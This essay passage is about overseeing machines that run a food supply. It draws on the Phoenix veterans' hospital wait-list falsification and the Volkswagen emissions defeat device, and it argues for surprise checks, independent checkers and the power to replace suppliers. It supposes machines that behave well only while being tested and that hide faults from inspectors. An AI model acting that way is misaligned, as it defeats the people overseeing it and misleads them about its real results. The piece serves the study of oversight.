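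This is a good answer, and it describes how large organisations already work. But it depends on honest reports, and a manager judged by a number has a reason to improve the number instead of the service. In 2014 the hospital for military veterans in Phoenix, Arizona, reported that new patients waited an average of 24 days for their first appointment. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs sampled 226 patients and found an average wait of 115 days. About 1,700 veterans were waiting but were not on the official list. Short waits counted towards managers' bonuses. The head of the department resigned two days after the inspector general's report, and the hospital's director lost her job later that year.

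The inspector general could discover this because the inspectors didn't rely on the hospital's own summary. This kind of check is fairly easy for bread, because inspectors can weigh deliveries at the shops and measure the grain in the silos without understanding how the machines plan. It is much harder to check whether the machines are wearing out the soil, or whether a new harvester has a hidden fault. A parliament that measured only bread might see plenty of it for ten years and then find that the soil was worn out.

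Machines can also behave well only while someone is testing them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers from West Virginia University caught the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. This software was simple, and a human-level machine would have many more ways to tell an inspection from a normal day. Surprise visits and measurements of real results are therefore more useful than demonstrations that the machine's owner arranges.

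People would probably need other machines to help with the harder checks. If two independent checkers each missed one fault in ten, together they would miss only one in a hundred. But machines with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A checker from a different company may therefore be less independent than it looks, so it is worth keeping some checks that a person can do with simple equipment, such as a weighbridge.

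Finally, people must be able to dismiss the machines. A board can threaten to replace a chief executive because other people can do the job and the company will survive the change. The region's parliament is in a weaker position if it has one supplier and 60 days of grain. Its threat would be more credible if it had two suppliers and the right to transfer a tenth of the mills from one to the other each month. It could then punish bad work without stopping the whole food supply, and it could compare the two suppliers' results.
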